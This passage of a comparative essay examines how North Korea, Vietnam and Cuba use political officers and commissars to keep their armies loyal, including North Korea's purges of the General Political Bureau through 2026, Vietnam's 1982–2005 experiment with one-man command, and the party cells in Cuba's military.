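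One reason is that the regime decided who would starve. According to Byman and Lind, the army, the security services and high officials received the most and best food. Residents of Pyongyang sometimes got double the rations of people in the provinces. Most of the starvation seems to have been in about 35 rural counties, concentrated in the northeast, which the regime closed to the World Food Programme. Most soldiers served far from there. Hutchinson's study places 70 to 80 per cent of the army south of a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan. The Sixth Corps, however, was stationed in the northeast, among hungry civilians and close to Chinese money across the border.

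Kim Jong Il made the army's privileged position official policy under the slogan "military first", or *songun*. He called the army the main force of the revolution, a role that Marxists had traditionally given to the workers. In a 1997 speech he justified this by claiming that his father had founded the army before the party. Byman and Lind date the main reforms to the same year. The National Defence Commission, which Kim chaired, became the country's most powerful body, and generals rose above party officials on guest lists for state events. The army ran its own economy, which received national resources first. Analysts estimated that military spending took up at least a quarter of national output.

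The policy gave generals much to lose in a coup, but it cannot explain why other corps stayed quiet in 1995 if the reforms came two years later. *Saving Socialism* reports that Kim worried about the army becoming a rival centre of power and wanted total ideological control over it, so political officers kept their role while the army gained status.

### How much credit the political officers deserve

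Byman and Lind attribute the regime's survival to six methods. Three guard against a popular revolution: preventing independent social groups from forming, controlling ideas and information, and using force, including punishing an offender's whole family. The other three guard mainly against coups.

The first of these is buying the loyalty of an elite of 200 to 5,000 people with posts, housing and imported luxuries. The second is getting foreign governments to help pay for it. North Korea obtained more than $6 billion in aid from the late 1990s onward, including some from its enemies. The third is coup-proofing. Kim Jong Il gave key jobs to relatives and to graduates of the Mangyongdae Revolutionary School, which Kim Yong Chun had attended. He also kept separate forces to defend himself and the capital, a Guard Command of about 50,000 and a Pyongyang Defence Command of about 70,000. Both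 had tanks and artillery, and a corps that marched on Pyongyang would have had to fight them.

Political officers play a small part in this account. Byman and Lind list the General Political Bureau as one of several agencies that watched the army and reported separately to Kim, and they describe the Military Security Command as a counterweight to the bureau.

Byman and Lind consider the objection that only strong regimes may be able to use these methods, which would make the methods a sign of strength rather than its cause. They concede that this has some merit, but reply that informants, for instance, plainly make resistance harder. That is reasonable, though it does not show how much each method contributed. Their forecast was less successful. In 2010 they thought the regime might collapse if Kim Jong Il died suddenly without preparing an heir. He died the next year after hurried preparations,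 and the army accepted his son.

A simpler explanation for the army's loyalty is that officers expected to fall if the regime did. In *Another Myanmar?*, Lankov argues that they know they must stay united with the Kims to survive. An officer who believed this would have stayed loyal through the famine even without a commissar in the unit.

The best argument for the political officers comes from Hwang Jang Yop, a senior party official who defected in 1997. In a remark to Daily NK's readers, quoted after his death, he said that a coup needs political foundations and that party organs inside the army make it impossible to build them. Hwang knew the party well but was not a soldier. His point is strongest for plots that need several units. Officers in one corps may grow rich together and trust each other, but they would still have to approach strangers in the next corps, each of whom has his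 own commissar and security officer.

But every corps had political officers, so they cannot explain why the Sixth got into trouble and the others mostly did not. The Sixth was different because it was stationed in an area with both hunger and smuggling money. Political officers probably helped to stop trouble from spreading between units. Inside the Sixth Corps, they either failed to report it or took part, and the regime needed informants and security agents from outside to find it.

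## North Korea: Kim Jong Un's purges of the political officers' own headquarters

When Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in December 2011, the General Political Bureau was his best means of controlling the army but also a possible rival. The army had built up businesses under the "military first" policy, and the Bureau's officers audited them. Kim has still not found a reliable way to supervise the Bureau. Since 2012 he has replaced its director at least six times, and the regime has executed some of its officers and publicly condemned others.

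### A bureau with its own money

The Bureau's financial power lies in its organisation department, which also handles party discipline. According to 38 North's *Recent Changes in Kim Jong Un's High Command* (2018), the department has branch offices near military bases, each with its own finance unit. These units set production quotas, allocate resources and audit the army's factories, farms and fisheries. They also have planning and audit powers over 36 to 50 trading corporations belonging to the defence ministry and the General Staff, which gives their officials an opportunity to take some of the companies' foreign currency.

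The Bureau has less control over promotions than its reputation suggests. According to 38 North, it has full authority only over promotions of non-commissioned officers. For officers, it submits its files to a separate Cadres' Bureau, which draws up its own list. Other parts of the high command and the Organization and Guidance Department then negotiate over the names before Kim sees them. A bribe to a political officer could therefore buy a good file, but others would still have to agree to the promotion.

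Kim strengthened the Bureau before he tried to weaken it. He had worked with it since 2007, when his father was preparing him for power. From 2012 to 2015 he used its political powers to discipline the ministry and the General Staff, and he gave its former officers so many security posts that Gause calls them the "GPB Mafia", after the Bureau's initials. According to 38 North, this probably made the Bureau's senior and middle ranks arrogant, and by early 2017 they could have become an obstacle to Kim's policies.

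Political officers could have obstructed Kim without a coup by carrying out orders half-heartedly, declining to press commanders to obey them, or holding back people and materials. 38 North's *Personnel Adjustments at KPA General Political Bureau* describes this kind of resistance as the main danger, along with theft of any aid from South Korea.

The 2018 study of the high command describes a remote threat to Kim's own safety, partly because it estimates that there are 200,000 to 300,000 political officers. That figure looks far too high for full-time officers. If all 1.28 million troops served in companies of 120, the army would have about 10,700 companies, and even five political officers in each would total only about 53,000. The estimate may include part-time party secretaries and committee members, who would be much less useful to a plotter.

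### Choe Ryong Hae and Hwang Pyong So

In April 2012 Kim made Choe Ryong Hae director of the Bureau. Choe was a civilian party official who had recently been made a vice marshal. His father, Choe Hyon, had become defence minister under Kim Il Sung during the purge of 1968. The post had been without a permanent holder since Jo Myong Rok, director from 1995, died in 2010.

Three months later the party's leadership removed Ri Yong Ho, the chief of the General Staff, from all his posts. State media blamed illness. Many outside analysts suspected, without direct evidence, that Ri had resisted losing army trading companies to civilian control. Kim had put a party man in charge of the political officers before dismissing the most prominent professional soldier.

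Kim also moved some of the army's economic work away from the Bureau. The General Logistical Department, which supplies the troops, had formally belonged to the defence ministry but had been closer to the Bureau in practice. According to 38 North, the ministry's first vice minister ran it directly from 2012. Between 2014 and 2017 the ministry also took over construction units that had been spread across the high command's three main bodies. But the Bureau kept its audit powers, which probably offered better opportunities for bribes than managing supplies did.

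Hwang Pyong So replaced Choe as the Bureau's director in the spring of 2014. He came from a senior post in the Organization and Guidance Department, which was supposed to oversee the Bureau. His appointment might have made that oversight stricter, but it might also have made the department slower to investigate, since any scandal would embarrass one of its own people.

### The inspection of 2017

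From July to November 2017, the Organization and Guidance Department investigated the entire Bureau for the first time since 1996. Kim Dong Su ranks the department's inspections as the highest level the army can face. That November, South Korea's intelligence service told legislators that Choe Ryong Hae, a former director of the Bureau, had directed the investigation, which would mean he was investigating his successor.

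Senior political officers had reportedly taken bribes for promotions. 38 North considers this probably accurate, but only one of several reasons for the inspection. Fishing boats linked to army production units had been drifting ashore in Japan, which embarrassed Pyongyang. The Bureau had been wasting labour and materials on civilian building projects. International sanctions were also reducing the income of the army's trading companies, which may have led managers to skim more from what was left. Since the organisation department audited these businesses, the inspectors could hold it responsible for nearly all of these failures. The regime executed several political officers that autumn.

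The fate of the Bureau's leaders is less clear. South Korean intelligence reported that the regime had punished both Hwang and his deputy Kim Won Hong, a former state security minister. According to other reports, Hwang was in prison or doing manual labour. In February 2018, a little over three months after his removal, Hwang reappeared as a deputy director in a party department, most likely the Organization and Guidance Department, where he had worked before. 38 North infers that he had either informed on his subordinates or accepted the blame for lax management.

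Hwang's absence may have been fairly ordinary. According to the same study, senior North Korean officials usually spend about 12 weeks between posts being debriefed and taught at a party or political school. A three-month disappearance followed by a return to an old job fits that routine at least as well as it fits a prison sentence. Kim Won Hong did not return in the same way, and according to 38 North, Son Chol Ju, a career political officer, quite possibly took over his duties. Son became head of the organisation department in November 2017, but this was not known outside North Korea until May 2018.

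### Seven directors in fourteen years

Jo Myong Rok held the directorship for 15 years. Kim Jong Un's directors have averaged about two.

| Director | In office | Background | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe Ryong Hae | April 2012 to spring 2014 | Civilian party official | Headed the national assembly; lost his Central Committee seat in February 2026 |
| Hwang Pyong So | Spring 2014 to November 2017 | Organization and Guidance Department | Deputy director in a party department by February 2018 |
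| Kim Jong Gak | Around the start of 2018 to May 2018 | Corps commander, later the Bureau's senior deputy director | Replaced within months |
| Kim Su Gil | May 2018 to January 2021 | Political officer, then party chief of Pyongyang | Returned to civilian party work |
| Kwon Yong Jin | January 2021 to June 2022 | Army officer | Unclear |
| Jong Kyong Thaek | June 2022 to 2025 or 2026 | State security minister | Reduced in rank in May 2025, later replaced |
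| Kim Song Gi | In office by August 2026 | Little known abroad | Defence minister since August 2026, perhaps in both posts |

Kim Jong Un often chose outsiders to lead the Bureau, but not always. Kim Jong Gak had commanded a corps but had also run the Bureau's daily business for the ailing Jo. Kim Su Gil had been a career political officer until 2014, when Kim Jong Un moved him to civilian work as head of the Pyongyang party committee. The committee had been full of followers of Jang Song Thaek, Kim Jong Un's uncle by marriage, whom Kim Jong Un had executed four months earlier. Kim Su Gil took over the Bureau in similar circumstances, and his experience of cleaning up after a purge may have mattered more than whether he was an outsider.

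These careers are hard to interpret while they are happening. In late May 2018, 38 North gave even odds that Kim Jong Gak would become defence minister or chief of the General Staff, because he had recently been promoted to the leadership's top bodies. Within weeks it emerged that No Kwang Chol was defence minister and, reportedly, that Ri Yong Gil was chief of the General Staff. 38 North then judged that Kim Jong Gak's appointment had probably been temporary from the start, which may be right, although his promotions had first suggested otherwise.

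Kim also demotes officials, a punishment he can reverse. Demoted officials keep their experience and contacts but learn that the value of both depends on his favour. In July 2021 Kim Jong Gwan, who had just lost his post as defence minister, appeared at a ceremony in a general's uniform instead of a vice marshal's, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Ri Yong-gil, once rumored executed, presumed appointed as Defense Minister*. Jong Kyong Thaek lost rank in May 2025, in a reshuffle at a meeting of the party's military commission that followed an accident involving a new warship. The commission also sent out new political commissars and appointed six corps-level commanders, according to The Korea Times (2025).

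The recovery can be quick. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* reported that Pak Jong Chon, a veteran general, lost his Central Committee seat at that month's party congress. Six months later he was back on the committee and had become vice-chairman of the military commission. Choe Ryong Hae lost his seat at the same congress, and North Korea Leadership Watch's *Party Congress Drinks Last of the Summer Wine* considers it highly probable that the regime has confiscated his assets and broken up his network. Choe belonged to the older generation that Kim was retiring, so his fall may not be a delayed punishment for anything he did at the Bureau.

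Kim makes most of these changes at party meetings. He has held three party congresses, in 2016, 2021 and 2026, whereas his father held none. The most recent ran from 19 to 25 February (Kwak 2026, *North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress*), drew 7,000 participants and replaced just over half of the Central Committee. Kim has also addressed the army's lower ranks in person. In October 2026 he spoke about training and low-level leadership at a two-day meeting of company leaders, the third of its kind (Zwirko 2026, *Kim Jong Un rallies junior commanders to build ‘world’s strongest’ army*). Such meetings let Kim give instructions without relying on the Bureau to pass them down.

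### The organisation department fails again

The drawback of short tenures is that a director who expects to leave after two years depends on deputies who know the files. Pak Hui Chol, the deputy in charge of organisation, stayed for four years and served under at least two directors while running the trade in posts that the regime exposed in 2026. The same department had been at the centre of the 2017 investigation.

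Kim Dong Su writes that the section of the Organization and Guidance Department responsible for the army gets its regular reports through the Bureau's organisation division. If that was still true under Pak, the party's inspectors were learning about the army from the division that was selling its posts. Kim Il Sung had complained of a similar problem in 1969, when the generals controlled the political officers' reports.

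According to the Chinese magazine China Newsweek (2026), the Organization and Guidance Department normally appoints the deputy for organisation from outside the army's political service, and the appointee outranks most generals in party standing. Pak was only a major general. If he followed the usual route, the department's own appointee ran the scheme. But Pak's earlier career is obscure, and there has been at least one exception to the rule, Son Chol Ju, who had spent his career in the Bureau before taking the job in 2017.

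The party's Central Committee announced in June 2026 that it was handing Pak to the judicial authorities. On 10 July Kim assembled leaders of the party, government and army to hear the case. State media reported that Pak had taken large bribes for four years, stolen houses, filled important posts with flatterers and "created special illusions about him" (quoted in The Korea Times, *NK leader denounces corruption in military at rare meeting*, 2026). The court sentenced Pak and some of his associates, but the official report did not disclose the sentences.

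RTHK's *Kim Jong Un denounces military official for corruption* (2026) reports that Kim called Pak's corruption a "political crime". He did so because the charges included obstructing the leader's sole command of the army, and Kim wants officers to owe their posts to him alone. North Korea seldom discloses corruption this high in the army, though in early 2025 Kim publicly punished officials of a county party committee for a drinking party. Such publicity is risky, and Daily NK reports that North Koreans responded by calling for a wider investigation of the country's power organs.

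In June Kim also dismissed Kim Jae Ryong, the head of the Organization and Guidance Department, and restored his predecessor, Jo Yong Won. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) describes the dismissal as a likely punishment for poor oversight. That would be odd, because Kim Jae Ryong had held the job for only four months, while Jo had missed the scheme for more than three years. According to 38 North, Jo had been head from June 2022 until early 2026, which covers nearly all of Pak's time in office. Kim Jong Un may have needed someone to punish and trusted nobody more than Jo.

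### Whether the party or Kim gained

Some analysts see these changes as the party regaining the control over the army that it had lost under the "military first" policy. Others think Kim is keeping every institution, including the party's own departments, too weak to challenge him.

Substantial evidence supports the first view, that the party gained from the purges. A party department carried out the 2017 inspection, party officials have led the Bureau, and party bodies now meet regularly and announce their decisions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026* (2026) suggests that Kim Song Gi's move from the Bureau to the defence ministry may be another attempt to strengthen party oversight. In 2018 38 North also described the changes at the Bureau as tighter party control. It rejected the idea that they showed Kim was weak, arguing that a weak leader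 could not have survived the reaction to an attack on such a powerful organisation. That is a good answer to doubts about Kim's authority, but it doesn't establish that the party gained.

Yang Moo-jin, a professor at the University of North Korean Studies, reads the Pak case as a warning that Kim has everyone under constant surveillance. Park (2026), in *A purge among North Korean generals*, reports a similar view, that generals growing comfortable with the army's expanding economic role must remember that they answer to Kim alone. If that role is expanding, Kim's earlier efforts to take business away from the army did not last.

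The second view explains more. Kim dismissed the head of the party's most important department in 2020 and again in 2026, which he would have had little reason to do if he mainly wanted a stronger party. By 2020 he also had a second party department investigating generals. The North Korean constitution that South Korea published in May 2026 requires unconditional obedience to his leadership and no longer glorifies his father and grandfather. 38 North concludes that it places his authority above both the party and the state.

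The reshuffle of August 2026 doesn't fit either view neatly. Xinhua's *DPRK ruling party convenes key military meeting* (2026) relays the official announcement, which made Kim Song Gi defence minister but named no new director of the Bureau. 38 North infers that he appears to hold both posts, while the Institute for the Study of War calls him the Bureau's former director. If he does hold both, this revives an arrangement from before 1995, when O Jin U was both minister and director. A leader who feared every strong institution would be unlikely to combine the two posts.

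The same meeting moved Yu Kwang U, who headed the Military Security Command, to help run the Bureau. It gave his old job to Om Ju Ho, the air force's political commissar, so a political officer now runs the security officers. Kim seems willing to let people he trusts, such as Jo Yong Won, gain power as long as he can remove them. His control of the Bureau therefore depends heavily on his own judgement of people, which a successor would not inherit.

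### The troops in Russia

Since the autumn of 2024, North Korean troops have fought for Russia against Ukraine, far from the headquarters that normally supervise them. The deployment could show how well political control works in war, but little reliable evidence has emerged about the political officers' role.

North Korea Leadership Watch identifies Colonel General Kim Yong Bok, a former head of the special operations forces, as commander of the light infantry sent to Russia. His political counterpart is not publicly known. The army normally puts a political instructor in every company, so the thousands of soldiers Kim Jong Un sent abroad probably had them too, but the army may have changed the units' structure to fit Russian command.

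In January 2025 South Korea's intelligence service told legislators that notes found on dead North Korean soldiers showed that the authorities had pressed them to kill themselves before capture. If the notes are genuine, political teaching reached the front, but it is unclear from them whether a political officer gave the instruction there or the soldiers had learned it before they left. Fear for their families could have had the same effect.

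Kim has since used the North Korean soldiers killed fighting for Russia in that teaching. In April 2026 he opened a museum to them at a ceremony attended by senior Russian officials, and presented their sacrifice as an example of absolute loyalty to the leader and the party. Evidence about how commanders worked with their political officers in Russia would be more useful. Outsiders do not know whether a commander there still needed a political officer's signature to move troops, or what happened when a Russian general wanted an attack before the two had agreed to it.

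## Vietnam: from commissars to one-man command and back, 1982 to 2005

Vietnam's Communist Party removed the commissars from the army in December 1982 and brought them back in July 2005, each time by a resolution of the Politburo, its top decision-making body. Vietnam offers the closest thing to an experiment among the four countries because the party ruled throughout. The most detailed account is Nguyễn (2023), *Sự phát triển tư duy, lý luận về cơ chế Đảng lãnh*, a history of party control over the army. Nguyễn works at the defence ministry's Political Academy and finds faults in every arrangement the party has tried except the current one.

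### One regiment, six sets of rules

The party has run its regiments in six different ways.

| Years | Political officer | Regiment's party committee | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944–48 | Commissar, equal to the commander | Led the unit in principle | Unclear if the two officers disagreed |
| 1948–52 | Commissar, acting for the party | Abolished | Commissar |
| 1952–82 | Commissar, beside the commander | Decided policies and plans | Committee |
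| 1982–85 | Deputy commander for politics | Survived, with a full-time secretary | Commander |
| 1985–2005 | Deputy commander for politics | Led the unit, with the deputy as secretary | Committee, on paper |
| Since 2005 | Commissar | Leads the unit | Committee, though the commander alone commands |

Before 1948 the commander and the political officer had equal powers and shared responsibility for military decisions, so neither could overrule the other. If the commander wanted to attack at once and the political officer wanted to wait for reinforcements, they could refer the dispute to their superiors, but that takes time in a battle. In September 1947 the party's military leaders complained that commanders and political officers held back out of deference to each other, and that command easily broke down when they disagreed.

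From October 1948 the commissar could settle the matter alone. The National Defence Journal adds that commissars did not directly command operations unless the commander was absent. So a commissar could presumably forbid the attack but would not normally have led it. This arrangement began to weaken before the party formally ended it. According to Nguyễn, every unit in the Border Campaign of 1950 set up party organisations again to lead it.

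In May 1952 the party restored the committees throughout its main forces. That July, General Vo Nguyen Giap, who led the army, explained in a directive that the committee was to discuss and settle policies and plans, and the commander and commissar were to decide together how to carry them out. For example, the committee would decide whether to attack. The army fought most of its wars against France and the United States under these rules. Nguyễn admits that in some units committees did the officers' work, officers relied on the committees, and people competed for credit and blamed one another for mistakes.

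After December 1982 the commander could order an attack without the political officer's consent. The political officer, now a deputy, could object but not forbid it. The Politburo abolished the party committees in divisions and all higher formations. Regiments kept theirs, but the committee's full-time secretary took direction from the deputy commander for politics, and the regiment's party organisation answered to a political office. The party now worked through a line of appointed officers instead of a chain of committees. The Politburo also abolished the regiment's political staff and created two bodies for collective discussion, a military council and a political council.

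The Politburo reversed most of this in July 1985. It restored the committees at every level, put commanders back under their authority and made each unit's deputy for politics the secretary of its committee. The deputy took orders from the commander but also led the committee that the commander had to obey. If the two disagreed over an attack, the one with the stronger personality or better connections probably prevailed. Nguyễn concedes that the rules for this relationship were unclear and partly contradictory.

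Since 2005 the regiment has again had a commissar who is not the commander's deputy. The commander still has one-man command, under the committee's leadership. Neither official history explains what happens if the two officers disagree about where the commander's authority ends. They also don't mention a countersignature like North Korea's, so the commander probably signs military orders alone.

### Why the Politburo tried one-man command

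In the passage Nguyễn quotes, the Politburo justified the 1982 change by saying that modern operations required fast, resolute and closely coordinated action, and that commanders had to respond to events on their own initiative. It added that the party's officers had matured enough to make the reform possible. Soviet leaders had justified one-man command in much the same way.

Vietnam's army did have new tasks, having occupied Cambodia since the end of 1978 and fought off a Chinese invasion early in 1979. The CIA's *Vietnam*, which used information up to August 1984, concluded that the army had been changing its command structure since 1978 to suit its new defence priorities and the needs of its occupation troops. This conclusion is about command in general, not commissars specifically, but it makes the official explanation more believable.

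Vietnam very probably copied its 1982 design from the Soviet Union, though Nguyễn does not mention a Soviet model. The two designs were very close, down to the deputy commander for politics, and Vietnam then depended on Moscow for nearly all its weapons and fuel. Ross (1984), in *Military Force Development in Vietnam*, expected Soviet military thought and advisers gradually to replace Chinese influence. The arrangement that Vietnam gave up in 1982 was also China's, and China was now the main enemy. An official historian writing after the Soviet collapse would have little reason to mention that the design was Soviet.

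The reform lasted two years and seven months. According to Nguyễn, commanders and officials violated the party's rules of collective decision-making, the party's leading role shrank, political work became less effective and the army's fighting strength declined. Nguyễn gives no figures or incidents to support this, and a decline in fighting strength during a long occupation could have had many causes. The complaint that party work had weakened also suited the political officers, who had lost rank and power. But the same Politburo that abolished the committees restored them in 1985, and leaders seldom reverse themselves so quickly without some real dissatisfaction.

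### Why the commissars came back

When communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, several communist armies stood aside. Vietnam's leaders came under pressure to separate the army from the party but rejected the idea at once, according to Hervouet and Thayer's *Armée et Parti au Viêt-Nam* (2001). In 1991 a party congress amended its statutes to place the armed forces under the party's "absolute and direct" control. The 1992 constitution required them to be ready to defend the socialist regime.

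Hervouet and Thayer also say that the 1991 congress retreated from one-man command, but Nguyễn dates the return of the committees to 1985 and the return of the commissars to 2005. Both accounts could be right if the congress strengthened the party's formal claim over the army but left the political officer as the commander's deputy. Nguyễn's dates for the posts are more reliable because they come from the resolutions that created and abolished those posts.

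The party restored the commissars in 2005, 14 years after the Soviet collapse, which casts some doubt on fear of a similar collapse as the main reason. The National Defence Journal argued that dropping commissars helped bring down the Soviet Union, but it did so in 2017, 12 years after Vietnam's commissars returned, and the argument fits the facts badly. The Soviet army had not had commissars since 1942, and Vietnam's regime survived even though its army, like the Soviet army, had political deputies instead of commissars in 1991.

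The confusion left by the 1985 compromise explains the timing at least as well as anxiety about the Soviet collapse does. The Politburo issued Resolution 51 on 20 July 2005, and the party's military leadership issued Resolution 513 on 17 November. Both are about combining one-man command with commissars, according to the National Defence Journal's *General Department of Politics of the Vietnam People’s Army and Party’s communication* (2024). The party therefore kept the name of the 1982 reform, and probably some of its substance, but removed the awkward post of a deputy who was also the commander's party superior. The Soviet collapse may have made the Politburo more willing to solve the problem by promoting the political officer.

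### What 22 years without a coup prove

Vietnam's army is not known to have attempted a coup between 1982 and 2005, but 22 years without an attempt is weak evidence that commissars are unnecessary. If the risk of an attempt had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of having none in 22 years would still have been about one in three (0.95²² ≈ 0.32). At 13 per cent a year, it would have been about one in 20. The record therefore rules out only a very high risk. The period from 1982 to 1985, when the army had no party committees above the regiment, is too short to rule out almost any level of risk.

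No coup attempt is known from the decades when Vietnam had commissars either, so there is no difference in outcome between the two periods for commissars to explain. Vietnam also still had political officers in the years without commissars. These deputies kept teaching the troops and running party work, and Hervouet and Thayer write that political officers have always had more power than their rank implied. At most, the Vietnamese case shows that a party can survive for two decades with political deputies in place of commissars.

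The later part of the period is better evidence than the early 1980s that the army would obey without commissars. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a strong foreign enemy makes a coup less attractive, and until the late 1980s Vietnam faced China on one border while fighting in Cambodia. It left Cambodia in 1989 and normalised relations with China in 1991. The army also lost influence. Le (2021), a Vietnam specialist at a Singapore research institute, notes that three full members of the Politburo elected in 1982 were generals, but only one general won a seat in 2001. The army had no commissars from 1991 to 2005 but still obeyed, even though it faced a weaker foreign threat and held fewer Politburo seats.

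The army had also been through large cuts. In 1987 the Politburo decided to withdraw from Cambodia and Laos, and it planned to release about 600,000 of the army's 1.26 million troops, including 100,000 officers, by the end of 1990. Some of the released troops went to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as workers. There is no sign of a mutiny, although officers who lose their careers have an obvious grievance. In return for the cuts, the party gave the army a large part in the new market economy.

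Outside scholars mostly explain this obedience by the overlap between the army's leaders and the party's. In 1984 Ross pointed out that General Van Tien Dung was at once defence minister, a Politburo member and chairman of the party committee that set military policy, so he would have been on both sides of any clash between the party and the army. Ross overstates the army's weight by counting five generals among the Politburo's full members, since two of the five, Do Muoi and Vo Van Kiet, were civilians. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

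*The Architecture and Evolution of Civil–Military Relations in Vietnam* (2024) makes a broader version of this case. It describes a "mutual embeddedness", in which party members fill the army and generals help make the party's policy. The methods of controlling the army have changed since 1975, but the embeddedness has not, which would explain why removing the commissars did so little harm. This explanation is more convincing than the official view that each new resolution saved the party's leadership from the faults of the last. But it has a similar weakness, because neither the embeddedness nor the army's obedience ever changed, so Vietnam's history alone cannot show that one caused the other.

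Scholars are less sure how independent the army has become within this arrangement. Hervouet and Thayer thought that by the late 1990s it looked more like the party's partner than its instrument. Part of their evidence was that speeches at the 1996 party congress mentioned the army's subordination less often. That is thin support, especially since the army's newspaper still professed absolute loyalty that year. In a separate paper, Thayer finds that the army became more professional and more autonomous as an institution even as its national political influence fell.

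The experience also leaves open whether Vietnamese officers are loyal to the party or to the nation. The difference mattered briefly in 2014, when China placed an oil rig in waters that Vietnam claims. In *People's or Party's Army in Vietnam?* (2015), Abuza describes growing calls for the army to put national interests before the party's, which became sharper after Hanoi seemed to back down. Abuza still considered the party's control of the army strong. Soldiers have never faced the hardest test of that control, however, because, as Le notes, the party has not had to deal with protests on the scale of those in Beijing in 1989.

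### General Department II

General Department II is the defence ministry's intelligence service. A 1997 decree requires it to collect information on anyone, at home or abroad, who plots against the party or the state. Several retired leaders have accused it of fabricating such plots to destroy its patrons' rivals.

The most detailed accusation comes from Nguyen Nam Khanh, a retired major-general and former deputy head of the General Political Department, the headquarters of the army's political officers. On 17 June 2004 he sent a 13-page letter to the party's leaders. Police searched the home of a retired security chief to try to stop it from spreading, but someone smuggled a copy abroad. *In preparation for the VCP Central Committee’s 10th Plenum in July*, by the Vietnam Committee on Human Rights, an exile group, summarises the letter.

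Khanh wrote that before the 1991 party congress, the service recorded false testimony from an agent called Sau Su. The testimony targeted General Giap and his allies, who were gaining ground in the party. During the same affair, the service warned that Mai Chi Tho, a former interior minister, was about to stage a coup. According to Khanh, the documents were realistic enough to deceive the Politburo and the party's general secretary.

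He also described an agent called T4, who had supposedly infiltrated the CIA. T4 supplied hundreds of reports naming Vietnamese leaders whom the Americans were said to be manipulating. The service paid at least $81,000 for T4's work, but Khanh says the service had invented the agent. The reports implicated Giap, two prime ministers and Le Kha Phieu, a former head of the General Political Department who led the party from 1997 to 2001.

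Such reports are hard to disprove. A leader who reads that a colleague is working with the CIA cannot question the source without exposing it, and only the service that wrote the report knows whether the source exists. In North Korea, a false report from the security officers might conflict with one from the political officers, but Vietnam's political officers watched the troops below them and had little independent knowledge of what Politburo members were doing.

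The law made outside checks harder still. Under a 1996 ordinance and the 1997 decree, the service answered to the party leadership and the president, not to the government or the National Assembly. Khanh claimed that the service had drafted both texts itself. Prime Minister Vo Van Kiet, who was among those T4's reports accused, told Khanh that he had thought for six months before signing the decree. Nong Duc Manh signed the ordinance as head of the National Assembly, and a year later one of the service's bulletins linked him to a businessman in a major corruption case.

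These remain allegations. The exile group campaigns against Vietnam's government, and Khanh came from the political officers' headquarters, which had its own interests in the army. His letter does cite bulletins by number and date, which anyone with access to the files could check. The group later released letters from other veterans, including Giap, in the Vietnam Committee on Human Rights' *At the 61st session of the UN Commission Human Rights*. Giap was one of the alleged victims, so his support adds more prominence than independent evidence. The police search suggests that the authorities feared the letter, but they would have feared it even if it were false.

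If Khanh is even broadly right, leaders used the service that was supposed to protect them in their quarrels with one another. The warning about Mai Chi Tho is also a reason to be careful with reports of plots in closed regimes. Had it leaked without Khanh's letter, historians might now record a coup attempt in the years without commissars. The Politburo restored the commissars 13 months after he wrote, but neither official history connects the two events.

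### Political officers in high office

Political officers in Vietnam can rise to high office outside the army. Nguyen Chi Thanh, who headed the General Political Department, joined the seven-member Politburo in 1951. Ngo Xuan Lich moved from the same post to the defence ministry in 2016. Luong Cuong, his successor at the department, became president in October 2024.

Professional commanders have not always welcomed this. Before the party congress of 2021, Cuong looked like the natural choice for defence minister because he was senior to his rival, Phan Van Giang, the chief of the General Staff. According to Le, many of the army's leaders felt that a commander should have the job after five years under a political general. Giang was over the party's age limit for the Politburo, so the party gave him an exemption. Both men joined the Politburo, and Giang became minister.

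The army's share of the Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo comes, also grew. The army had 18 of 175 full members in 2011, 20 of 180 in 2016 and 23 (12.8 per cent) in 2021, when it was the largest single bloc. Le attributes the growth mainly to tension with China in the South China Sea and to the success of army businesses such as the telecommunications company Viettel. The commissars' return in 2005 therefore did not keep the army out of politics. Political generals hold some of the army's seats, so a larger bloc can strengthen the party's representatives in the army as well as its commanders.

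### Party secretaries as commissars

Outside the regular units, Vietnam also uses civilian politicians to supervise soldiers. The party's general secretary heads the Central Military Commission, the party's highest body in the army. In the provinces, the party secretary heads the military party committee, according to Vương's *New regulations of the Politburo on party organization in the Vietnam People's*. The same regulation gives the province's military commander a seat on the provincial party's standing committee, while the political officer sits only on the larger executive committee, so the commander ranks higher, at least in the local party.

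The overlap is greatest in the communes, the lowest level of local government, whose military commands run the militia. Phạm (2026) reports in *The number of Deputy Commanders of the Military Command at the commune* that, under a government resolution that took effect on 26 January 2026, the commune's party secretary is also the command's political commissar. The party has also agreed to bring regular army officers into these commands, according to Lao Động's *Report deadline for Politburo on project to bring military officers to commune*. A professional officer may therefore command the militia alongside a commissar who is a local politician.

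A party secretary does not depend on the army for promotion and is less likely than a career political officer to cover up for a commander. But a secretary has a commune to run and may know little about military work, so the deputy commissar probably does much of the daily supervision. The government's resolution expires at the end of February 2027, and the defence ministry is due to propose changes to the permanent rules on militia commands before then.

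## Cuba: political sections run by officers, and the Ochoa trial of 1989

Cuba's Communist Party has never given its political officers the authority that commissars have held in Vietnam. Army officers run the party's organisation inside the armed forces, and its rules forbid criticism of commanders' orders. Party supervision was therefore weaker in Cuba than political supervision in the other three countries. Yet in 1989 Fidel Castro's government arrested, tried and shot General Arnaldo Ochoa, one of the country's most decorated officers, within 31 days, and there is no sign that any unit resisted.

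### Party cells that could not question an order

The government began training "revolutionary instructors" for the armed forces in the early 1960s. According to *From Fidelismo to Raulismo*, a study of how Cuba's leaders control the army, commanders resisted them. The instructors served at the commanders' discretion and were supposed to raise the commanders' prestige. The army had abandoned this commissar-like arrangement by the mid-1960s. elTOQUE's *Cuba’s Military Might and the Crisis in Venezuela* instead dates a dual system of political commissars and counterintelligence officers to 1966. The rules that LeoGrande describes gave political officers none of a commissar's power over orders, whatever their title was by then.

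Setting up party cells in the army began in December 1963 and took three years. To avoid repeating Aníbal Escalante's dismissals of guerrilla veterans, the leaders chose political instructors from within the armed forces to do the work. The instructors took a course, consulted specialists from other socialist countries and practised by building the party among civilians. After a trial in one unit of the Western Army, they set up cells in one army at a time.

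A candidate for party membership in a civilian workplace needed the approval of 70 per cent of colleagues, but in the army the instructors only told a unit whom they had chosen. Soldiers, corporals and sergeants met separately to nominate "exemplary fighters", so that nobody had to criticise a superior. Officers needed no nomination, because the party assumed that their rank showed they were good communists. As a result, nearly 70 per cent of party members in the armed forces were officers.

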